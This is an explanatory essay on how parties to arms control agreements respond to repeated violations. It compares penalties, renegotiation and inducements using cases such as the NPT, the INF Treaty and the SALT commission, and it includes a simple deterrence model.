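# How international agreements on emerging weapons respond to repeated violation: penalties, renegotiation and inducements

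## What happens after a violation is detected

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit, give up or never acquire certain weapons. Many of these agreements concern emerging weapons, which were new or still spreading when the agreement was made, such as submarines and poison gas after the First World War and nuclear and biological weapons later. Drafts of an agreement on artificial intelligence raise similar problems. States often break these promises. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) call agreements of the past century that nobody violated "rare indeed". When a state violates an agreement, the other parties can punish it, negotiate a new agreement with it, offer it inducements to comply, or do little.

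The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" Governments were then discussing a nuclear test ban, and most of the debate was about how to detect cheating. Iklé thought they also needed to consider how to respond to it. He argued that even excellent inspection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

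Suppose a violation gains the violator G, the other parties detect it with probability p and respond to a detected violation with probability r, and their response imposes a loss of C on the violator. A state that weighs only gains and losses expects to benefit from violating whenever G is larger than p × r × C. A perfect inspection system raises p to 1 but does not change r. If the other parties then respond to only one detected violation in ten, the loss they impose must be more than ten times the violator's gain to deter such a state.

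An earlier RAND Corporation study by Iklé (1960), *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted the possible consequences into four types: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He saw restoration alone as a weak deterrent, because a violator who risks only a return to open competition on equal terms loses nothing by trying to cheat ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). He therefore wanted the injured side to show that it would spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.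 That is expensive for the enforcer too, which gives a violator some reason to doubt the threat.

### From evidence to response

A case can stall at any of several steps between a satellite photograph and a penalty. Monitoring is the gathering of data. Verification, as the former US arms control official Edward Ifft strictly defines it in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), is a political judgment about whether a state is keeping its obligations. Inspectors usually leave that judgment to others, so an inspection team under a US-Soviet treaty might report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation". The people who make the judgment don't always see the best evidence, because intelligence services protect their sources.

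A treaty body or another party may then make a noncompliance finding, a formal judgment that the state has broken its obligations. If the state does not correct the violation, the treaty body can refer the case, normally to the United Nations Security Council. Someone must choose a response, and governments must carry it out. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the early 2000s by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that in practice states ignore many Security Council resolutions, and that a few governments can undermine a collective decision by refusing to apply it.

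The procedure for nuclear violations has the most written steps. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors, made up of some of the member governments, can ask a state to remedy its noncompliance. The Board can also curtail technical assistance, demand the return of material and equipment, and recommend that the agency's General Conference, where all members vote, suspend the state's membership rights. It can report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Of the two, only the Council can make decisions that bind UN members. It can send fact-finders, impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the action.

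In 2003 the Board reported North Korea to both bodies. Ifft observed that neither had acted two years later, and the Council's resolutions against North Korea began only in 2006. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) rates the tools for ensuring compliance with the NPT as fairly good but identifies enforcement as the main weakness, because divisions in the Board and the Council can block a firm response.

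The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its officials can take up a small infringement directly with the government concerned. An Executive Council of member states handles more serious doubts about compliance. The conference of all parties can demand redress, recommend collective measures and suspend a member's rights, as it did Syria's in 2021. It can also bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN, where the same vetoes apply.

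Some treaties also let a party demand a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. UNIDIR distinguishes a "green light" rule, under which the inspection needs a vote in favour, from a "red light" rule, under which it goes ahead unless a vote stops it. A state under suspicion needs far more supporters to block an inspection under the red-light rule. The snapback provision in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applies the red-light rule to penalties. Suspended sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to stop them, so a veto cannot prevent their return.

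The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. If the suspected state or an ally holds a veto, the case can end before anyone establishes the facts. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an illegal Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some people in the West believed them, as Ifft recounts. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

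Treaties between Washington and Moscow have referred disputes to joint commissions, such as the Standing Consultative Commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Special Verification Commission under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (the INF Treaty). These commissions meet in private and decide by consensus, so they cannot rule against a state without its agreement. When they deadlock, the injured party can only respond on its own, with measures up to and including withdrawal from the treaty.

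Opinions of these commissions differ sharply. Ifft thinks they have generally worked, and points to the more than 100 agreements and joint statements produced by the commission for the START treaty on strategic arms. Caspar Weinberger, US defense secretary in the 1980s, called the Standing Consultative Commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept", a line that Roberts repeats. The two views are closer than they sound, because a private forum suits a misunderstanding that both sides want to clear up but has no means to make a government comply once it has decided to cheat.

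### The range of responses

*Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) describes enforcement measures as ranging from "soft" ones, such as technical help, to "hard" ones, such as sanctions. A fuller list should also include taking no action.

| Response | What the other parties do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Leave the violation unanswered, from convenience or doubt about the evidence | The violator keeps its gain |
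| Consultation | Ask for an explanation, privately at first, and settle what the text means | Works only if the violator cooperates |
| Revised terms | Amend the agreement or replace it with a new one | The violator has to consent, and may ask a price |
| Aid | Offer technical help, fuel, trade or security assurances for compliance | Somebody has to keep paying |
| Loss of rights | Withhold votes, seats, data or technical assistance under the treaty | Hurts only a state that values membership |
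| Sanctions | Restrict trade, finance or military cooperation | Often slow, and needs many governments |
| Matching breach | Build or deploy what the treaty forbids | Useless if the enforcer does not want the weapon |
| Force | Threaten, bomb, invade or occupy | Very costly, and rare |

An enforcer can penalize a violation through loss of rights, sanctions, matching breach or force. It can also offer aid as an inducement to comply, or renegotiate by revising the terms. Enforcers often combine these responses. For example, they threaten sanctions while they negotiate, or lift sanctions in return for a new agreement.

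The available responses depend partly on whether the other parties want the banned weapon and on how many parties the treaty has. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 and, as Roberts points out, was not going to rebuild them just because Russia had kept some. A matching breach made more sense under the missile limits and test bans of the Cold War, because each side wanted the weapons it was forgoing. A violation of a treaty between two rivals threatens the other party directly, while a violation of a treaty with a hundred parties may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Roberts found that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's.

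### What treaty law permits

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Article 60 covers a "material breach", which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Secret production of a banned weapon would plainly qualify, while a late report rarely would.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a bilateral treaty allows the other party to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If the treaty is multilateral, the other parties may unanimously suspend or end it, either towards the violator alone or among everyone. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one state's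 breach "radically changes the position of every party". A ban on a powerful weapon fits that description well, since each state's restraint depends on the restraint of its rivals. Article 60 does not override a treaty's own rules on breach.

A state that wants to use these rights must notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections (Article 65). Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if it knows the facts and by its conduct accepts that the treaty remains in force, so tolerating violations for years can weaken its legal position as well as its political one.

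These remedies are modest, since Article 60 releases the injured party from its own promises but gives it no right to impose sanctions or use force, which need another legal basis, such as a Security Council resolution. Release may even suit the violator. If NPT members responded to a state's secret bomb programme by terminating the treaty with that state, they would free it from its promise not to build a bomb. Article 52 also limits renegotiation under pressure by voiding any treaty obtained through a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter.

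### Which violations count as repeated

Much noncompliance is trivial, such as missing deadlines, submitting incomplete data or failing to pass the laws that a treaty requires. Ifft includes the United States among the governments responsible for such lapses. He distinguishes them from violations that matter mainly because politicians and the press take them up, and from violations that could shift a military balance. A single lapse that the state corrects when others point it out needs little more than a reminder.

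Other cases are disputes about meaning. The English text of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere referred to radioactive "debris", while the Russian text used *osadki*, which has a slightly different meaning. Both texts were authentic, so the two governments could look at the same data and disagree about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Under a later treaty that capped the size of underground tests, the seismic readings were clear, but it was uncertain how to convert them into explosive yield.

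Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides. A state that does so and then builds the weapon has not violated that treaty, however alarming its conduct. Preparations can also be legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparing for them, and the NPT allows a state to build a peaceful nuclear industry that would shorten its path to a bomb if it withdrew.

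Violation becomes repeated when a state persists after the other parties have confronted it, or complies for a time and then breaks the same obligation or its replacement. In each year from 2014 to 2017, US State Department reports charged Russia with violating the INF Treaty, according to Russia Matters. These four findings concerned one continuing violation. In an agreement-violation cycle, a state violates an agreement, a crisis follows, and the state enters a new agreement that it also violates. Choosing between penalties, new terms and payments is hardest in such a cycle, because the enforcer has already tried one response and has to decide whether to try it again.

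### How many agreements have any oversight

Most of the institutions above belong to a few well-known treaties. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, covers a wider range, sorting 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks, and at the third, they can only consult. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50. The paper counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

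The list comes from a database of arms control agreements that a working group at Uppsala University maintains and describes in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The 40% figure deserves more caution, because a team of four produced it from a two-day research event in April 2026 and their article does not explain how they assigned agreements to levels. The article's heading refers to 40% of "all regulated weapons", but the team counted agreements. Each agreement counts once, so an obscure nineteenth-century pact has the same weight as the NPT. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* uses the same database but leaves agreements made before 1963 out of its comparison.

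Parties to a treaty without oversight provisions can still watch each other closely. The 1963 test ban contains no procedure for disputes or enforcement, yet Washington and Moscow argued for years about each other's compliance. So while the figure is good evidence that states often sign agreements with no means of checking compliance, it is only weak evidence of how often violations go unnoticed.

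A second team at the same event, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. *Trust but Quantify* gave the START I treaty between Washington and Moscow 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. The team chose the weights themselves, so the exact numbers mean little, but a gap that wide fits what the treaty texts provide. They attribute the gap to politics more than to the danger of the weapons, because two rivals of equal strength can each insist on inspecting the other, while large multilateral treaties mostly end up with less inspection. Neither team measured what governments did after catching a violator, which was Iklé's question.

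### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main views on how to treat a state that repeatedly violates an agreement. Some argue that enforcers should impose penalties that outweigh the gains from violation, and keep them in place. Others argue that a broken agreement often has bad terms or no longer fits the balance of power, so the parties do better to revise or replace it. A third group would make compliance more valuable to the violator through aid, trade or security assurances. The disagreement is partly about why states comply. Dunworth contrasts a view of states as calculators of immediate self-interest, which favours sanctions, with one that stresses reputation and long-term commitment, which favours help and encouragement. It is also about whether enforcers can sustain a penalty for longer than the violator can bear it, whether a new deal ends the violations or leads the violator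 and other states to expect better terms from violating, and whether compliance lasts after the inducements end. History can partly answer these questions.

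## The case for penalties

Supporters of penalties expect a government that violates an agreement without consequences to do it again, and other governments to learn from its example. Dodge (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this view in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank sceptical of arms control. She argues that Moscow has rarely faced substantial consequences for its violations, and that Germany grew bolder between the wars because the Allies let earlier violations pass. On Germany, she follows the historian Barton Whaley, who called Allied impotence "a spur to ever more audacious infractions". She adds that Russia expanded its banned missile programme after Washington publicly accused it in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty.

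Dodge offers less evidence for the claim that other states copy violators. She believes the Soviet Union learned from Germany's experience that cautious democracies seldom punish violations, and that China can now see this too. This is plausible, but she is inferring what leaders thought from how their governments behaved.

A Hoover Institution essay from 2015, when the Iran deal was still a proposal, describes the history of arms control agreements as "the history of violations". It suggests that one reason violators escape penalties is that governments that want to trade with Iran have good reason to overlook its breaches. Nearly all the essay's examples are of states that cheated, though, so they can't show how often states comply.

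### High compliance and easy agreements

By the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists who studied compliance more broadly had found that states keep most of their international agreements even though penalties are rare. They inferred that penalties matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the inference.

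They illustrate the problem with the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals does any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and hears equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states seldom put much effort into negotiating agreements that they expect everyone to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the agreements require little.

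Downs and colleagues therefore look at the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The US-Soviet agreements reached in the 1970s through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Neither government needed much threat of penalties to stay within these limits.

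Later treaties fit the argument less well. START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and the INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles, yet neither relied on written penalties. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer" to this. They suggest that the Soviet political system was changing so much that earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to test.

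The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its parties, who also cheated more. Downs and colleagues report that the US carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, that an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth, and that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The treaty's wording was vague in places, but that doesn't explain the oversized ships.

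*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a broader test. Downs and two colleagues scored fifty multilateral environmental agreements for depth, meaning how much they demand of their members, and for the strength of their enforcement provisions. The correlation between the two was 0.74, though only ten of the agreements named a specific sanction, fine or similar measure. The result suggests that governments think demanding agreements need penalties. It is weaker evidence that penalties produce compliance, and it comes from environmental law, where a secret violation rarely threatens anyone's survival. Downs also explains that an effective threat doesn't have to be carried out, so how rarely penalties are imposed proves little either way.

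### How large a penalty must be

The link between depth and enforcement rests on a calculation that any potential violator can make. Suppose two states have an agreement that lasts many years. Each receives R in a year when both comply. A state that cheats in a year when the other complies receives a larger amount, T. If the other state detects the violation, it stops cooperating for k years, then resumes. In each of those k years, the violator receives only P, which is less than R. As before, p is the chance of detection. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of benefit next year, so a state with d = 0.9 treats next year's benefits as worth 90% of this year's.

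Cheating once gains the state T − R straight away. With probability p, it then loses R − P in each of the next k years, and the later losses count for less. Cheating therefore does not pay if

T − R ≤ p(R − P)(d + d² + … + dᵏ)

If R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and d = 0.9, then T − R and R − P both equal 2 and cancel out, so the penalty deters cheating if p(d + d² + … + dᵏ) is at least 1. When detection is certain (p = 1), a one-year penalty gives only 0.9, but a two-year penalty gives 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is enough. If the other state detects only half of all violations (p = 0.5), a two-year penalty gives 0.855, so the penalty must last three years, which gives 1.22.

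A deeper agreement requires states to give up more, so a state usually gains more by cheating on it. If T rises to 7, the same expression has to reach 2 instead of 1. The table gives the shortest penalty that deters cheating in each case.

| Chance of detection | Cheating pays 5 | Cheating pays 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 2 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1 in 4 | 6 years | 21 years |
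| 1 in 10 | No length is enough | No length is enough |

In the bottom row even a permanent penalty fails, because the discounted years total 9, and a tenth of that is only 0.9. A harsher penalty could still work. If sanctions on top of the lost cooperation lowered P from 1 to −2, a six-year penalty would deter a state that gains 5 from cheating, even at one chance in ten. This arithmetic supports Iklé's view that an enforcer must do more than restore open competition.

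The condition assumes that the other state always responds to a violation it detects. If it only sometimes responds, p × r replaces p, where r is again the chance of a response. The other state is likely to hesitate, since it also gives up the benefits of cooperation while the penalty lasts.

Downs and colleagues worked through a similar model for trade. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts, with a discount factor of 0.95. A 5% cut needs a penalty lasting two periods, and the deepest cut that even a permanent penalty can sustain is 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but deeper cuts need longer penalties because they increase the temptation to cheat more than the benefit of complying. They also point out that a penalty must at least cancel out the violator's gain, which may be more or less than the harm to the victim.

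A government can see a violation where there is none, and if it retaliates, the other side may retaliate in turn. Downs recommends combining a heavier penalty with a higher standard of proof. He notes that politicians find the higher standard awkward, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations while they wait for better evidence.

Oil tanker regulation is one of the clearest successes in this literature. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rules made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so it is unclear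 how much each change contributed. The case also makes penalties look somewhat more promising than they are for arms agreements, because a port loses little by detaining a ship, whereas an enforcer of an arms agreement may have to give up trade or risk a war.

### What the penalties school recommends

Much of the practical advice comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the 2018 study by Koch and colleagues, Dodge's paper, and *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the remarks from a September 2025 symposium. These opinions are not independent, because Susan Koch also spoke at the symposium and reviewed Dodge's first draft.

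Their most consistent advice is to decide on responses before signing. Koch and colleagues want the government to identify the likeliest violations and its preferred responses in advance, and to set only red lines it is prepared to enforce. Dodge wants Congress to require the administration to state concrete consequences for violations, though she concedes that such a statement can't bind later administrations. Her cautionary example is New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons. Before ratification, the State Department argued that the United States could answer cheating by loading many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Russia later refused inspections and suspended the treaty in 2023, but the United States did not carry out that threat.

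Planning for violations can fail when officials misjudge which ones are likely. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, officials thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar, because American satellites were almost certain to detect it. The Soviet Union built one anyway, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. To catch such misjudgements, Koch and colleagues recommend a "red team", a group of officials whose job is to challenge the assumptions behind a treaty, as does Dodge. The Reagan administration ordered one in 1982 to work out how the Soviets might cheat. Koch and colleagues would start it earlier, before the government decides whether to negotiate.

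The school also wants to deny the violator any gain, which lowers T in the formula. Dodge wants the United States to be able to conduct a fully instrumented nuclear test within two years, and to make substantially more than the planned 80 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear warheads) a year. A rival that expects a quick American response has less to gain from a secret head start. But the same capacity would let the United States break out of an agreement quickly, and rivals may insist on having it too. Dodge gives this little weight because she doubts that American programmes drive what other states build.

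Better detection helps as well. Koch and colleagues propose changing Reagan's motto "trust but verify" to "verify but still don't trust". Detection also has to last as long as the limits do. The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, after 13 years. Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008.

Finally, these writers want individual governments to stay free to act when others will not. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, told the National Institute for Public Policy symposium that Britain, France and Germany were slow to acknowledge Russia's violation of the INF treaty, apparently because they feared that acknowledging it would end the treaty. Koch and colleagues want Security Council resolutions to authorise states to enforce them, for example by intercepting suspect cargo at sea. They also suggest armed escorts for inspectors after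 a war, and would recognise a national right to use force as a last resort. Using force without the Council's approval is legally doubtful except in self-defence.

Trade negotiators found a less drastic way to stop reluctant partners from blocking penalties. Under the old world trade rules, a government that lost a dispute could veto retaliation against itself, and the members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. This is a red-light rule, like the snapback provision in the Iran deal. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the 1990s without the WTO rule.

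### Colin Gray's paradox

Some members of this school doubt that even good penalties can rescue arms control between enemies. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Gray argued that serious arms control regimes are "achievable only between states who do not need them", a line that Koch and colleagues quote with some sympathy. Hostile states have the most to gain from limits because each fears the other's weapons. But their hostility also makes each want an advantage, so they reject limits on the weapons they value most, or accept the limits and cheat. Friendly states can agree easily, but they have less need for limits because they are unlikely to fight anyway.

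In the terms used above, hostility raises T, the gain from cheating. Gray claims that between real enemies this gain exceeds any penalty the other side could impose.

The history of US-Russian treaties gives him some support. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, observed in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, that agreements became relatively easy to reach once the ideological conflict with Moscow had faded. The 2002 Moscow Treaty was negotiated quickly and brought the largest numerical reductions of any nuclear arms treaty. Arms control then declined along with the relationship. The Krasnoyarsk radar fits the same pattern if Dodge is right that the Soviet Union admitted the violation because of political change in Moscow rather than American pressure. But Edelman also considers Soviet correction of such violations a prerequisite for the treaties that followed, which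 helps the case for penalties because it gives a government that wants a new agreement a reason to correct its violations of the last one.

Gray's paradox is still too strong as a general rule. The deterrence condition allows for a middle case, in which both sides are tempted to cheat but the available penalty outweighs the temptation. An agreement would then restrain states that would otherwise have armed. Gray gives good reasons to expect such cases to be rare, but they don't show that none exist. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and it ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A defender of Gray could reply that both governments kept testing underground and so gave up little, or, for the INF Treaty, that relations were already improving. Similar replies are available for almost any treaty that worked, so the paradox is hard to refute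 and not very useful for predicting which agreements will fail.

Writers' recommendations depend partly on how far they accept Gray's argument. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties as it has usually practised them. Koch and colleagues would still sign treaties that serve the national interest, and they think the INF Treaty did so when it was signed. Ford told the symposium that he is not a "die-hard arms control skeptic". He objects that the response was too slow, since more than ten years passed between Russia's first test of the banned missile and the American withdrawal in 2019.

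### Objections to penalties

Penalties often hurt people who had no part in the violation. Sanctions severely damaged North Korea's economy, but, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, its government continued its nuclear programme. The objection is practical as well as moral, because a penalty deters only to the extent that it hurts the people who decide, and a dictatorship can shift most of the harm onto everyone else. Ronald Mitchell, the political scientist who studied the tanker rules, similarly argued that if one party answers a violation by breaking the same rule, it may hurt parties that complied while barely affecting the violator. Downs replies that the response can take any form that hurts the violator enough, such as a fine or the loss of some unrelated benefit. This reply addresses Mitchell's point better than it does the problem of sanctions on a closed dictatorship.

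A penalty can also make a violator more defiant. Koch and colleagues found that the threat of military occupation was the most effective sanction against Germany in the short term, but think it may have increased German resentment of the peace settlement. They judge that the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 was counterproductive, because Iraq cooperated less afterwards. Yet Iraq cooperated more in late 2002, when it faced the much greater threat of invasion. A moderate penalty may therefore be the worst choice in some cases, since it can convince a government that it needs the weapon without being severe enough to make it give the weapon up.

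Other critics say that strict enforcement discourages states from joining. Downs compared seven environmental agreements that began with few members and strong enforcement with fourteen that began with broad membership and weak obligations. The strict agreements increased their membership by an average of 308%, while nearly a third of the loose ones appeared to have achieved nothing. The sample is tiny, though, and a small group can grow by a large percentage more easily than a large one. Starting with few members is also a problem for weapons agreements, which may be of little use until the most dangerous states have joined.

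The last objection is that a penalty may destroy the agreement it was meant to protect. Dodge thinks this fear is a main cause of weak enforcement, since governments tolerate violations to preserve a treaty. Supporters of penalties answer that a treaty only one party obeys is not worth keeping. Edelman found that reasoning understandable in the case of the INF Treaty, which limited only two countries, one of which was cheating. But leaving a treaty punishes a violator only if the violator wants to keep it. As Edelman recounts in the CSBA brief, Russia's defence minister was complaining about the INF Treaty to his American counterpart by 2005, and President Vladimir Putin publicly called it outdated in 2007. For such a government, P may be no worse than R. If so, the right-hand side of the deterrence condition is zero or negative, and threatening to end the treaty cannot deter a violation,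 however long the threat lasts.

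## The case for repairing and renegotiating agreements

Better terms may keep a government in a treaty it no longer values, when threats to end the treaty cannot. The best-known case for repairing agreements starts from the broader claim that governments seldom break their promises deliberately. The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) make this claim in *On Compliance* and argue that sanctions suit only the worst cases. Their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, contrasts the usual "enforcement" model with a "managerial" one, in which governments, international officials and private organisations secure compliance by continually discussing what a treaty requires.

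Abram and Antonia Chayes take it as a working assumption that states usually comply with treaties. They doubt that anyone could prove this by counting, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait, but they explain why it is plausible. States help to write the treaties they sign, so the terms usually serve their interests to some degree. Officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to weigh its advantages and disadvantages again, and governments generally accept that they ought to keep treaties. If many parties break a treaty anyway, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain did not reflect the parties' interests. The parties would then have good reason to change the terms before punishing anyone.

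### Three sources of noncompliance

Chayes and Chayes trace most noncompliance to ambiguous terms, lack of capacity, and the time needed to make the changes a treaty requires. The ABM Treaty, for example, required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of a country but didn't define how wide that area was. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and whether this was allowed was open to dispute. More detailed treaties leave less room for such disputes, but they also create loopholes, because a long list of banned items implies that anything missing from it is legal.

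Some governments cannot do what they promised. Four years after states signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported how much of them they consumed. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. The same problem can affect arms control. Several of the Soviet Union's successor states may have lacked the knowledge or money to destroy weapons as START required.

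Finally, large changes take years, so judging a treaty at a single point in time can make it look less successful than it is. Governments often begin with weak obligations and strengthen them later. The 1985 ozone convention required no cuts in CFC consumption, the 1987 protocol required a 50% cut by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by that date.

Chayes and Chayes recommend resolving ambiguity through clearer rules and better dispute procedures, giving technical and financial help to states that lack the capacity to comply, and using openness and persuasion to bring policies into line over time. They think sanctions are too costly, too hard to organise and too uncertain in effect to achieve this. They also question the legitimacy of sanctions, calling systems that depend on extensive coercion "authoritarian and unjust". When the United States used trade sanctions against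 countries that broke world trade rules, many critics accused it of breaking those rules itself.

Chayes and Chayes would also tolerate some violations. They think treaties need only an "acceptable" level of compliance, just as American police rarely stop drivers who exceed the speed limit by a few miles an hour. The Reagan administration reported many alleged Soviet violations but never seriously tried to leave the treaties concerned because, in Chayes and Chayes's view, the violations did not threaten the basic bargain. The speeding analogy is weaker for weapons that can shift a military balance in small numbers, and they accept that security treaties generally demand stricter compliance.

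### How the parties repair an agreement

The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the ABM Treaty and the 1972 interim agreement on missiles, shows how repair works. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and staff, who met at least twice a year. In the United States, intelligence agencies studied any suspicious activity, an interagency group made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise it with the commission. The two delegations then exchanged explanations and, where they could, drafted a common text.

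The commission's handling of a Soviet delay in dismantling old missile launchers in 1976 is a good example. The interim agreement let the Soviet Union put more missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers, under procedures that the commission had completed in July 1974. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was due to have dismantled 51, but 41 were unfinished. American officials were preparing to complain when the Soviet side admitted the delay. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials before then. It kept both promises, according to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

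Under the extended deadline, the Soviet Union had to delay its new submarines until it had dismantled the old launchers, so it gained little from being late. A supporter of penalties could approve of this condition.

Another tool is an agreed interpretation, which settles what the existing text means. From 1973 the United States placed shelters of about 2,700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos while it modernised them. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment, which the interim agreement banned, while the United States said the shelters kept out bad weather. In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviet Union was still dissatisfied. In May 1979, during the SALT II negotiations, the United States stopped using the shelters, and the new treaty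 recorded a common understanding against them. Diplomats settled the last part of the roughly six-year dispute outside the commission.

The State Department published this account when it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had reason to emphasise success. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* described a similar government report from February 1978 as an attempt to calm critics' fears. But the State Department admitted that the Soviet Union had given inaccurate notice of dismantling some test launchers, and it listed the Soviet complaints about American conduct.

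If interpretation is not enough, the parties can amend the treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to amend the ABM Treaty to allow each of them one missile defence site instead of two. Amendments normally need the same ratification as the original treaty, which lets a dissatisfied party block them. Some treaties therefore put technical rules in an annex that the members can change by vote.

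Review conferences give the parties a regular occasion to discuss such changes. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the commission carried out the first in 1977. The NPT's conferences instead let states without nuclear weapons keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm, as *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) explains. This gives dissatisfied governments a way to complain without leaving the treaty.

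Sometimes the parties settle a dispute by relaxing a limit. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes a case under START, which prohibited adding warheads to existing types of missile and required any new type to be substantially different. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24, although the two missiles were essentially identical. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher and attach a red box to its canister so that inspectors could tell the missiles apart. The United States chose not to call the change a violation, even though it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed.

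Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said in 2010 that no dispute under the first START treaty had ever become an alleged violation (The Moscow Times, 2010). The red box makes this record less impressive, because a government can choose not to allege violations. Still, START remained in force until 2009, and Washington may reasonably have valued the treaty's inspections more than a strict reading of one rule.

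### Agreements that expect trouble

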